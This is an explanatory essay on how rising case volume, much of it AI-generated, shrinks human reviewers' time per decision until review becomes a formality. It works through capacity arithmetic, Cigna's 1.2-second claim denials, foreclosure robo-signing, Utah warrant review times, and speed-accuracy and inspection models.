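# How much time human reviewers get per decision when volume grows, and when their review stops being a check

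## What case-by-case review is for, and what volume does to it

In case-by-case review, a person looks at each output of a process and approves or rejects it before it takes effect. An insurer's doctor signs each refusal of payment, a patent examiner grants or refuses each application, and a software engineer approves each change to a program before it goes live. Machines now produce much of this material in finished form, and they can do so faster than people can read it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat human capacity to check work as the binding limit on what AI can add to an economy, because the cost of producing work falls as computing power grows, while checking it still takes human hours. This result comes from an economic model, not a measurement.

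Suppose ten reviewers each spend seven hours a day checking files that a machine has prepared, for a total of 4,200 minutes. If 500 files arrive in a day, each can get 8.4 minutes. If the office then connects the machine to more sources and 20,000 files arrive, the same ten people can spend an average of only 12.6 seconds on each file to clear the day's work, though they still sign the same form. A fortyfold rise is steep, but real offices do see surges. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

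The 12.6 seconds are the *time per decision*, the working time a reviewer spends on one case. This excludes time in the queue, so a file can wait three weeks and then get 12 seconds. *Throughput* is the number of cases the desk decides in a given period, here 20,000 a day. If the manager therefore requires each reviewer to decide 2,000 files a day, that requirement is a *caseload quota*. Moderation firms and claims departments usually track *average handling time*, which is total working time divided by cases closed. This average can hide large differences between cases. A reviewer who studies one file for an hour and clicks through 299 others at one second each has an average handling time of about 13 seconds.

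Other terms describe the quality of the verdicts. If 2 percent of the files are wrong before review, the *error base rate* is 2 percent, or 10 wrong files in 500. If the reviewers reject 8 of those 10, their *catch rate* is 80 percent. If they also reject 5 of the 490 correct files, their *false override rate* is about 1 percent. Judging a reviewer takes both rates, because someone who rejects every file has a perfect catch rate. Judgments generally grow less accurate as people spend less time on them, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy tradeoff*. But even if accuracy stays the same, more errors get through as volume grows. At 20,000 files a day, the same base rate produces 400 wrong files, and with a catch rate of 80 percent, 80 of them get through instead of 2.

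A review desk cannot tell from its ordinary records what share of errors it catches, because a missed error and a correct approval look the same there. One way to measure this is the *seeded error*, a case known to be wrong that a supervisor places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it.

Reviewers with 2,000 files and seven hours may also stop opening files one at a time and use *batch approval*, which means signing off many cases with one action. Writing software has a mild form of this. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students working with AI feedback, describes the usual commercial design as an itemised list of suggested revisions followed by a single question about accepting them.

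### The capacity condition

Whether 8.4 minutes is enough, or 12.6 seconds, depends on the *full-depth review time*: the time a competent reviewer needs to examine one case as thoroughly as its purpose requires. Assume six minutes for the files on this desk. Naito writes the condition for a substantive review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the full-depth review time per case, and C is the reviewer time available in the same period. Dividing both sides by C gives V × L / C ≤ 1. The left-hand side is the *capacity ratio*, the reviewer hours needed to examine every case at full depth divided by the reviewer hours available. Above 1, some cases must get less than a full examination. (Naito himself works with the inverse, C/(VL), under the name of coverage ratio.)

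| Files per day | Average time per decision if all are cleared | Hours needed at six minutes each | Capacity ratio (70 hours available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.4 minutes | 50 | 0.71 |
| 700 | 6 minutes | 70 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 minutes | 200 | 2.9 |
| 20,000 | 12.6 seconds | 2,000 | 28.6 |

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is sound, but an office may not have one stable value of L, since some files take two minutes and others an hour. A tired reviewer may also give less than seven hours of full attention in seven hours of work.

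One reason to stay well below a ratio of 1 is that files arrive irregularly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts as a queue with random arrivals. In such a queue, the load must stay strictly below capacity or waiting times grow without bound. Even below that point, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. For the desk, this factor is 2.5 at 500 files a day, 13 at 650 and 69 at 690. If a manager plans for 690 files a day because the desk "can do 700", the queue will be long and reviewers will be constantly tempted to hurry.

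The other reason is that missed errors come back. Bartolucci and Vivo count both the review and the later repair of errors it missed as load. In their worked example, a review takes half an hour, but reviewers miss an error in 15 percent of drafts, and the rework on those drafts raises the average human time per draft to 0.85 hours. An office that counted only the half hour in L would leave out about two fifths of its true load. The example is theoretical, with invented parameters and no field data, but rework adds to the load of any office that has to fix the errors it misses.

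### What a review can do

In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision system, among them correcting errors, giving reasons to the person affected, slowing the system down, preserving jobs, and showing that somebody has done something. They argue that nobody can assess whether a reviewer improves a system without first knowing what the reviewer is there to do. When reviewers face high volume, three purposes matter most, and the time available affects each one differently.

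Catching errors depends directly on the time spent on the case, because a reviewer who finds a discrepancy on page nine of a file must first read that far. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to identify benefit fraud. The system could accuse claimants and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93 percent of such accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong. The comparison suggests that review helped, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Still, nearly half of the reviewed fraud findings were false, so a review can improve on automation and be too weak for most people to call it a check.

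Deterrence influences submitters before a reviewer opens their case. Its strength depends on the penalty and on how likely submitters think they are to be caught. arXiv, which hosts scientific papers before peer review, now relies partly on deterrence. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. An office can in principle deter by reviewing a few files thoroughly and imposing heavy penalties, so the time reviewers take on an average file matters only indirectly, once submitters learn that nobody is looking. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the arXiv rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

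Evidence that review deters is thin. The National Academies' *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989) gathered studies of American health insurers that had begun to require approval before hospital treatment. Hospital use dropped substantially at first and fell more in the reviewed groups than elsewhere, while outpatient care rose. Doctors may have stopped proposing admissions they would have to defend, or reviewers may have refused admissions that doctors proposed. A fall in total use does not distinguish between the two. The individual studies also had various methodological weaknesses.

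A review can also make a named person responsible. That requires only a signature, and signing takes the same time whether or not the reviewer has read the file. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person might legitimately answer for a decision when she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without them she is what the researchers Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for outcomes she could not affect. When her position also shields the organisation or the makers of the system, the term is "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver. At 12.6 seconds a file, the ten reviewers can still sign 20,000 files a day. An organisation that mainly wants someone to blame may therefore consider the review as useful as before, which is a good reason to ask what purpose it has in mind before accepting its claim that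 the review works.

### Deciding and confirming

The time a verdict takes also depends on what the reviewer has to produce. A reviewer who decides from scratch gets the evidence and an empty form. Even a bad answer takes her more than a second to reach and write down, and a partly empty form shows that she hasn't finished. If she gets a proposed answer along with the evidence, she can complete the case with one click on "approve", and the record is identical whether she read the file for six minutes or never opened it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, distinguishes interpreting outputs from merely ratifying them, and argues that scarce time and productivity targets push officials towards ratifying. In his own research, assistance that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to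 rely on it were later worse at noticing even obvious errors.

People are tempted to confirm AI suggestions even without a quota. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, found that participants kept suggested text partly because judging a suggestion is easier than composing a sentence. They often accepted a suggestion because it did not contradict what they had meant to say. A near fit does little harm in the opinion pieces they were writing, but it can do more in a claims file. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) is closer to case review. In this experiment, people checked labels that an AI had already attached to tables of emissions data. Some participants only had to mark a label as wrong, while others also had to supply the correction, which made rejecting a label more work than approving it. Those who had to supply the correction made fewer corrections, and both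 the catch rate and the false override rate fell, as they let more wrong labels stand but spoiled fewer right ones.

At many review desks, a reviewer who rejects a case has to give a reason, fill in a form and perhaps make a phone call, none of which an approval requires. When time runs short, reviewers approve a larger share of cases because approving is quicker.

### Four responses to a ratio above 1

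When a desk's capacity ratio passes 1, it can give each case less time, add reviewers, review fewer cases, or slow the intake. Most desks combine several of these options, each of which has limits.

When volume grows and nobody decides how to handle it, reviewers get less time per case. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures to expect from systems of AI agents. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen even when reviewers aren't lazy. In their model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the risk that it is wrong, and checks it only if that risk exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, including the delay to everyone else in the queue, κ is how effectively review removes errors,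 and K is the loss from an error that escapes. As the queue lengthens, θ rises and so does the threshold. In one of their calibrations, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11 percent to about 33 percent. The reviewer would previously have checked a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but now lets it pass unchecked, even though such drafts have become more common.

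Adding reviewers raises C, but the desk would need 286 people instead of ten, and more as volume kept growing. Naito calculates that if the load rises 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. He exempts institutions that control their own caseload, such as a hospital whose fixed staff use AI in diagnosis. Hiring may well keep pace there.

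An office can lower V by having people review only a sample of cases or only the doubtful ones. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes one such scheme. A model produces a set of plausible answers for each case, and the case goes to a person unless the set contains exactly one. When reviewers are scarce, the operator accepts a higher rate of misclassification, which shrinks the sets and sends fewer cases to the queue. If the desk is to spend six minutes on each file it reviews, it can take at most 3.5 percent of the 20,000. The other 96.5 percent take effect without human review, and honesty requires the office to disclose this.

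An office can also lower V by accepting fewer files. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025, partly to ease pressure on its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). arXiv now limits each submitter to two new papers a month. A public office may have less freedom to set such limits. The United States patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims per application in 2007, faced a court challenge, and withdrew the rule in 2009. Accepting every file and reviewing at a proper pace does not help, because a backlog builds up. The desk would finish 700 files on the first day and carry over 19,300. The expected wait is the backlog divided by throughput, so a file arriving the next morning would wait more than 27 working days.

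### The order of work

Anyone who has to judge such a desk, or set its workload, should first measure how long reviewers actually spend on each case, because the official average may conceal one file that took an hour and 299 that got only a click. They should then estimate how long a full review takes, since 12.6 seconds is far too short for a disability claim but may be enough to spot a blank page. Next, they should test the decisions themselves, with planted errors or a second reviewer, because the estimate may be too high or too low and reviewers with plenty of time can still approve everything. They should set the quota, cap or sample only after these steps. If an office sets the workload first, its reviewers will fit the work to the time allowed, and the logged times will then look like evidence that a file takes only 12.6 seconds.

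## Working out how many seconds each decision gets

Many organisations already record the working hours and case counts an auditor needs to calculate the time per decision. Most errors come from what people count as a decision or as work.

### The procedure

A decision is whatever the rule or promise behind the review applies to, usually one person's case, such as an insurance claim, a warrant application or an affidavit. Review time should therefore be divided by the number of cases, not clicks. If a doctor looks at a screen for ten seconds and then signs fifty denials at once, each patient's case gets a fifth of a second, but an auditor who counts clicks would report ten seconds per decision. The count should exclude cases that software settled without a person. It should include resubmitted cases, but it helps to mark them because a second look can fairly be shorter.

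The auditor then counts sign-offs for each reviewer separately, since a department's total can hide one person who does most of the signing, and finds the hours that went into them. The rota gives a ceiling, the hours in which the reviewer could have been reviewing. System logs that record when a reviewer opened a case and when she decided it give a tighter figure. The ceiling is crude but worth working out first. If a reviewer worked H hours and signed N cases, then

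average time per decision ≤ 3,600 × H / N seconds

If that is already far too short for the work, no finer log can rescue it.

An average doesn't show how much reviews vary in length, so the next step is to sort all the times and find the median, the fastest tenth and the share under a minute. Fifty approvals stamped with the same second are probably one action. The last step is to match each sign-off with a record that the reviewer opened the file. If there is no record of her opening it before she signed off, she did not look at it, unless she read it in another system or on paper.

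### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American insurer that covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis code on the same claim. It pays the claim if the pair is on Cigna's list and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed for a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

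In total, the doctors spent 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, on the denials. In that time they could have read at most 1,200 files (0.4 percent of the denials) at five minutes each, or 12,000 files (4 percent) at thirty seconds each.

ProPublica did not report when the timing behind the 1.2-second figure started and stopped, but the maximum time per case doesn't depend on it. Each month Cigna sends its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they cleared, and ProPublica published three directors' counts from early 2022. The last column below assumes that each doctor spent all of a 160-hour month on these cases.

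| Medical director | PxDx denials in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time possible per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| B | more than 80,000 | 27 hours | 14.4 seconds |
| C | more than 63,000 | 21 hours | 18.3 seconds |

The busiest of the three doctors denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Even if the reported average were badly wrong, that doctor could not have given each claim ten seconds. The spreadsheet lists cases handled, though, so the count of denials depends on former Cigna doctors, who told reporters that every case was a denial. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

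Batch approval explains how an average can fall to about a second. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That works out at 0.2 seconds a claim, a sixth of the reported average, and at least two patterns of work would make up the difference. The doctors may have signed one batch of fifty every minute and opened nothing, which for 300,000 claims makes 6,000 batches and 100 hours. Or they may have signed nearly everything at 0.2 seconds a claim and read a few files properly. If p is the share of files they read, at five minutes each, then

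0.2 × (1 − p) + 300 × p = 1.2

and p comes to about 0.33 percent, or 1,000 files out of 300,000. Both patterns have the same average, so only the times of individual claims would distinguish them.

Former Cigna employees said that medical directors saw no patient records for claims handled in batches. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed these claims. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Kisting-Leung and other policyholders who sued Cigna allege that doctors signed denials in batches of hundreds or thousands. The complaint takes the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica's article, so it doesn't provide an independent measurement.

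In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors and accused the media of misrepresenting it. In a fuller statement of facts, the company says the process applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and only after the patient has had the treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. Cigna also says that software pays 94 percent of these claims automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims. It says doctors can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with another diagnosis code, and that patients treated within its network should not get a bill.

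Cigna also disputes which cases belong in the count. In its motion to dismiss the policyholders' suit, Cigna blames a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first plaintiff, had an ultrasound because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer, and Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill. Cigna says most ultrasounds do not go through PxDx. If hers didn't, her denial may still have been wrong, but it isn't evidence about the 1.2-second figure.

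Most of this reply doesn't change the time per decision. The 94 percent don't belong in the calculation because no person decided them. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, about five million claims passed through PxDx in those two months. Dividing 100 hours among all of them would give 0.07 seconds each, which isn't how long anyone spent on a claim. The relevant part is Cigna's statement to ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Its statement of facts says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but doesn't give a time for that review. A doctor can perhaps glance at two codes in a second, but can't read a patient's records in that time.

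### Foreclosure affidavits

For the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, the figure for a reviewer's volume comes from sworn testimony rather than a log. In many states a lender must go to court to take a house, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the facts. As defaults rose after the housing crash, lenders and the firms that collected payments for them had employees sign these affidavits in bulk, which became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed for GMAC Mortgage, testified in depositions in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month.

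If Stephan worked 160 hours in the month, took no breaks and had no other duties, he had at most 57.6 seconds per document. That is little time to compare a sworn statement with a loan file, but it might be enough to read a short form, so the calculation alone leaves some doubt about whether he was checking the documents. He also testified that he did not read the affidavits in full before signing, which removed most of that doubt. An auditor who has only monthly counts can likewise ask reviewers in private what they look at before they sign. Accounts from Cigna's former doctors were more precise on this point than the company's spreadsheets.

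### Search warrants in Utah

The best public record of review times comes from judges deciding on search warrants. To get a warrant, an American police officer usually submits an affidavit setting out the evidence, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic system records, to the second, when the officer submits the application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) studied these times for 33,465 applications submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Of the applications that officers did not withdraw, judges approved 93 percent on the first attempt and 98 percent in the end.

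| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean | Mean without the 17 longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

Half the reviews took about three minutes or less, and 3,684 reviews (11 percent) took no more than one. The mean was almost 23 minutes because the recorded times included periods when a judge had left the review window open. The longest review lasted 126 days, during which the judge was obviously doing something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues removed 17 records longer than sixty hours, about one in 2,000, and the mean fell to nine minutes. Those 17 records held roughly 60 percent of all the recorded time. They barely affect the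 median, which is the main reason to prefer it.

This explains much of a public dispute. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the Utah judiciary objected to the study's methods and data and said that judges spend about 12 minutes on a warrant on average. The researchers' figure of three minutes is a median, but the radio station called it an average too, which made the two figures seem contradictory. A court system with a mean of 12 minutes can easily have a median of three, and the judiciary's figure falls between the study's own means of nine minutes and almost 23. The judiciary also says that it pointed out inaccuracies to the researchers almost a year before publication, but its statement gives no details that an outsider could check.

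When timing starts matters as much as which average is used. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) reported an earlier count of Utah's electronic warrants, in which only two dozen of more than 8,400, or 0.3 percent, took under a minute. The article's examples run from the officer's request to the judge's approval, so they seem to include the time before the judge opened the application. The 11 percent figure measures time only from when the judge opened it. The two counts cover different periods and perhaps different sets of warrants, but the waiting time probably accounts for much of the gap.

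Even a time measured from the opening usually overstates the review, since it includes interruptions and any editing of the warrant. But some judges reported that the software had logged them out mid-review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, though they concede that their copy of the data would probably not have shown it.

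The times also differ a great deal from judge to judge, so the statewide median of three minutes describes some judges poorly. About half the judges had a median of three minutes or less, twenty had two minutes or less, and a few took around a minute. In the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district.

The numbers don't clearly show that volume made the reviews short. Applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, but the average judge reviewed only 281 of them in almost three years. Each district usually has one judge on call, and in the busiest district that judge would have received about 15 a day. At ten minutes each, these would have taken two and a half hours. Judges on call also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, sometimes at night, so they may well have been short of time for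 other reasons. But in a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds, so judges were quick long before they received warrants on a screen. A manager who finds a three-minute median therefore can't assume that more staff would lengthen it.

### Easy cases and other people's work

Reviewers who spend little time on each decision usually say that the cases were easy or that somebody else had already done the work. Either explanation can be true, and both can be tested.

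The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described a judge who took 26 seconds over a nine-page affidavit before letting police search a massage parlour. Court officials suggested that in such quick approvals the judge might have already read and denied the affidavit and needed to check only the correction, or an officer might have filed several applications based on the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations and a third, offered by judges, that drink-driving cases shorten the times. Officers in those cases want a blood sample before the alcohol wears off, and they submit nearly identical forms.

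Repetition and resubmission do occur, but they don't account for the short review times. The median approval took 2:50. Judges approved drink-driving warrants faster, with a median of 1:58, but excluding those warrants raised the overall median only to 3:11. Counting only first submissions gave a median of 2:53, and removing every affidavit whose wording closely matched another's gave about 2:38.

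The researchers also checked whether reviews took longer when affidavits were longer, as they would if judges were reading them. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was no higher when they counted only the words that stated facts. This is weaker evidence against careful reading than it seems, because reviews that lasted for hours while a judge did other things would obscure the relation. After adjusting for the type of warrant, the judge, the district and the date, each additional 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. So judges probably do spend more time on longer affidavits, but less than they would need to read every additional word.

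Any office can run the same checks on its own log by working out the median for each type of case, and then again without repeats. It should also find out whether software removed the easy cases before reviewers saw the rest. If so, the remaining cases are harder on average, and the time per decision should rise once the office starts using the software. If it stays the same or falls, reviewers are probably giving hard cases the time they used to give easy ones. The exception is a queue that holds only cases a mechanical rule can settle, which is roughly how Cigna describes PxDx. A second may be enough to apply such a rule, but a doctor's signature then adds very little to the result.

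Time that other staff spend preparing a file can sometimes count too. In the usual process for insurance claims, a nurse screens the file before a medical director sees it. If the nurse spends ten minutes and the doctor one, an auditor checking how well the office catches errors should count all eleven. According to Muney, PxDx claims had no such nurse. A colleague's time also doesn't count when the purpose of the review is one particular person's independent judgment. Other people prepared the foreclosure affidavits, but Stephan swore that he had personal knowledge. A Utah prosecutor may go over an affidavit before the officer submits it, and that may well improve it, but the law requires a judge who is independent of the police and the prosecution, so the prosecutor's minutes cannot count as the judge's.

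### What a short time proves

A very short review time can show that the reviewer did not read the file. De Figueiredo and colleagues found a judge who approved a night-time, no-knock search 46 seconds after opening the supporting affidavit, which contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Reading it in that time would take a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, many times that of an ordinary reader. Unless the software restarted the clock or the judge had seen the text before, the judge did not read it. A long review time doesn't show that the reviewer did read the file, because a window can stay open for an hour without anyone looking at it.

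Review time alone doesn't show whether a decision was wrong. The researchers read 40 of the 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. Some were short or mostly described the officer's own career, so a quick look was reasonable. Others had faults, such as a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" with a cracked screen protector, which a judge approved in 39 seconds. It did not identify the phone's owner, so read literally, it let police seize anyone's. The researchers thought the mistake probably did no harm in practice. In a random sample of 231 approved warrants, they found several with weak grounds and more that were badly written but legally sufficient.

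Cigna made the same point in a later motion to dismiss, arguing that PxDx had cheaply identified claims the company "had a right to deny", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That may be true of many of the claims. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, refusing to pay is correct under the plan, no matter how quickly the doctor signs.

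Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that a careful reviewer would reverse, which would settle the question. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent in a letter to Cigna about PxDx, but that rate is for denials of requests made before treatment, which Cigna handles separately. Appeals against PxDx denials are weak evidence too, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

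One appeal shows why the time spent on a decision is not enough to tell whether the review was a real check. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 vitamin D test in 2021, which showed that he had a deficiency. Cigna's medical director denied the claim in a month when she denied about 60,000 others. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor cited his records and upheld the denial, saying they showed no previous deficiency. He then went to an outside reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had evidently seen more of the file than the first, but reached the same wrong answer.

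## Estimating the least time a review needs

A log can show that a judge spent 46 seconds on an affidavit, but judging whether that was too short requires an estimate of how long the affidavit takes to check. Since 1911, psychologists have studied how the accuracy of a judgment varies with the time spent on it, and industrial engineers have worked out how long an inspector must look at a product to find a defect. Most of this research concerns tasks far simpler than reviewing an insurance claim, but it gives an office two ways to estimate a minimum time and a method for testing the estimate on its own reviewers.

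### The speed-accuracy curve

In the 1911 experiment, a psychologist named Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and compared quick answers with slow ones. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes how later researchers took control of the time themselves, by setting deadlines or by having people answer at a signal. They could then plot accuracy against the time allowed. The usual formula for the result comes from Wickelgren's 1977 paper on the tradeoff, and *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, a study of how people respond to symbols on a screen, gives it as

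d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t−δ))) for t > δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that

Here t is the time spent on the case, and d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart. For a reviewer, it equals z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct files at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many she rejects. With a catch rate of 80 percent and a false override rate of 1 percent, d′ is about 3.2.

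The other three symbols describe the curve. The intercept, δ, is the time at which accuracy first rises above chance. Until then the reviewer has seen nothing that distinguishes a wrong file from a correct one, so if the only discrepancy is on page nine, δ is roughly the time she takes to reach that page. The rate, β, sets how fast accuracy grows afterwards. The asymptote, λ, is the level at which accuracy flattens out. More time can't prevent the remaining mistakes, because the file may lack a document, for example, or the reviewer may not know the rule. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* points out that accuracy has reached about 63 percent of its final level at time δ + 1/β.

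Suppose that for some desk δ is 20 seconds, 1/β is 60 seconds and λ is 3, and that reviewers keep their false override rate at 2 percent. The formula then gives these catch rates:

| Time per decision | d′ | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds or less | 0 | 2% |
| 50 seconds | 1.2 | 19% |
| 80 seconds | 1.9 | 44% |
| 140 seconds | 2.6 | 71% |
| 200 seconds | 2.9 | 79% |
| 260 seconds | 2.9 | 81% |
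| No limit | 3.0 | 83% |

In this invented example, an extra minute adds 27 percentage points for a reviewer who has 80 seconds, but less than 3 for one who has 200. A manager who cuts the time from 260 seconds to 200 will hardly see a difference, and may conclude that cutting another minute will do just as little harm.

Data from real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly. Wickelgren warned that "no one knows the correct mathematical form" of the curve for any mental process and offered this one only as an example. Accuracy sometimes rises gradually near δ instead of starting abruptly. Researchers have also fitted the curve mostly to decisions that take a few seconds at most, so applying it to a forty-page file assumes that longer decisions follow the same curve. The general shape, with no accuracy at first, then rapid gains and then a plateau, is a safer guide than any particular value.

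The curve also explains why two reviewers can look equally good until the workload rises. In an experiment that Heitz describes, people with high and low working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) had to identify a letter among distracting neighbours under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups started at chance and seemed to reach the same final accuracy, but the high-memory group reached it faster. An office that tests its reviewers without a time limit will miss such a difference.

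### Evidence and thresholds

Most psychologists explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by supposing that people gather evidence until they have enough. The mathematics comes partly from the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on problems such as whether to reject a batch of goods. An inspector draws one item at a time, updates the odds that the batch is bad, and stops when the odds pass a level she fixed in advance. If she sets a higher level, she has to draw more items, but a few unlucky draws are less likely to mislead her. *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* summarises the psychological version, in which evidence for each possible answer builds up in the mind and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first.

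On this account, a reviewer under pressure lowers her threshold and decides on less evidence. She may still feel that she has looked at every file, and in a sense she has. If she expects nearly all files to be correct, she also starts close to approval, which is one reason reviewers miss rare errors.

People can start deciding on less evidence even when nobody sets a deadline. Heitz describes experiments in which researchers changed only the pause between a person's answer and the next question. When the pause was short, many people answered faster and made more mistakes, because they could earn more by getting through more questions. Review software that opens the next file the moment a reviewer clicks may have the same effect in an office that pays or praises people for the number of files they close.

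Reviewers can also keep up by guessing on some cases and examining the rest properly. Ollman proposed in 1966 that this mixture explains the whole tradeoff between speed and accuracy, since more guesses lower both the average time and the average accuracy. Swensson later found that people did guess, but that in a harder task their accuracy still varied with time when he excluded the guesses. Guessing should appear in an office's log as a cluster of very short reviews separate from the rest. If reviewers have lowered their thresholds instead, all the review times will tend to shrink.

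### Searching for an error

Some errors are easy to recognise once the reviewer sees them, such as a missing signature or a wrong date, and most of the work lies in finding them. Industrial engineers treat this as a search problem. An inspector's eyes rest on one spot for about a third of a second before jumping to another. If the jumps are random and every glance has the same small chance of landing on the defect, then

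P(found by t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time it takes to find the defect. With τ = 30 seconds, each glance has about a 1 in 90 chance of landing on it. The inspector finds about 15 percent of defects in 5 seconds, 63 percent in 30 seconds and 95 percent in 90 seconds. To reach 99 percent she needs 138 seconds.

*Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, a paper by the engineer Colin Drury and colleagues, replaces the model's random jumps with a fixed order. An inspector who never looks at the same spot twice would cover all 90 spots in 30 seconds and find every defect she is able to see, whereas random search would miss 37 percent of them in the same time. Few people search either perfectly or at random, so a real reviewer probably falls between the two. A checklist that sets the order of inspection should help her miss fewer defects.

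The same line of research sets working speeds by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors. Another second of random search is worth spending as long as its chance of finding an error, multiplied by the cost of missing that error, exceeds the cost of the second. If q is the error base rate, K the cost of a missed error and c the cost of a second of the reviewer's time, the best time to stop is

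t = τ × ln(qK / cτ)

With τ = 30 seconds, a base rate of 2 percent and a reviewer who costs one cent a second, the best search time is about 105 seconds if a missed error costs $500 and 36 seconds if it costs $50. If it costs $10, the search isn't worth starting. The formula only helps where an office can put a price on an error, which is easier for a mistyped invoice than for a wrongly refused operation.

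An office can also make the search easier. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* distinguishes changes that make inspectors trade speed for accuracy from changes to the system that can improve both. If software marks the three pages where an error could be, τ may fall from 30 seconds to 10, and the reviewer will then find 95 percent of the errors in 30 seconds. This works only if the error is on one of those pages.

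### Building a floor from parts

Reading speed gives a simple estimate of the least time needed to review a written file. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between about 175 and 300. At the average speed, a reviewer reads about 5 words in 1.2 seconds, 79 words in 20 seconds and 198 words in 50 seconds. Jeffrey Stephan's maximum of 57.6 seconds per foreclosure document was enough to read about 229 words. An average reader would need more than 11 minutes to read the nearly 2,700 words of facts that the Utah judge approved in 46 seconds.

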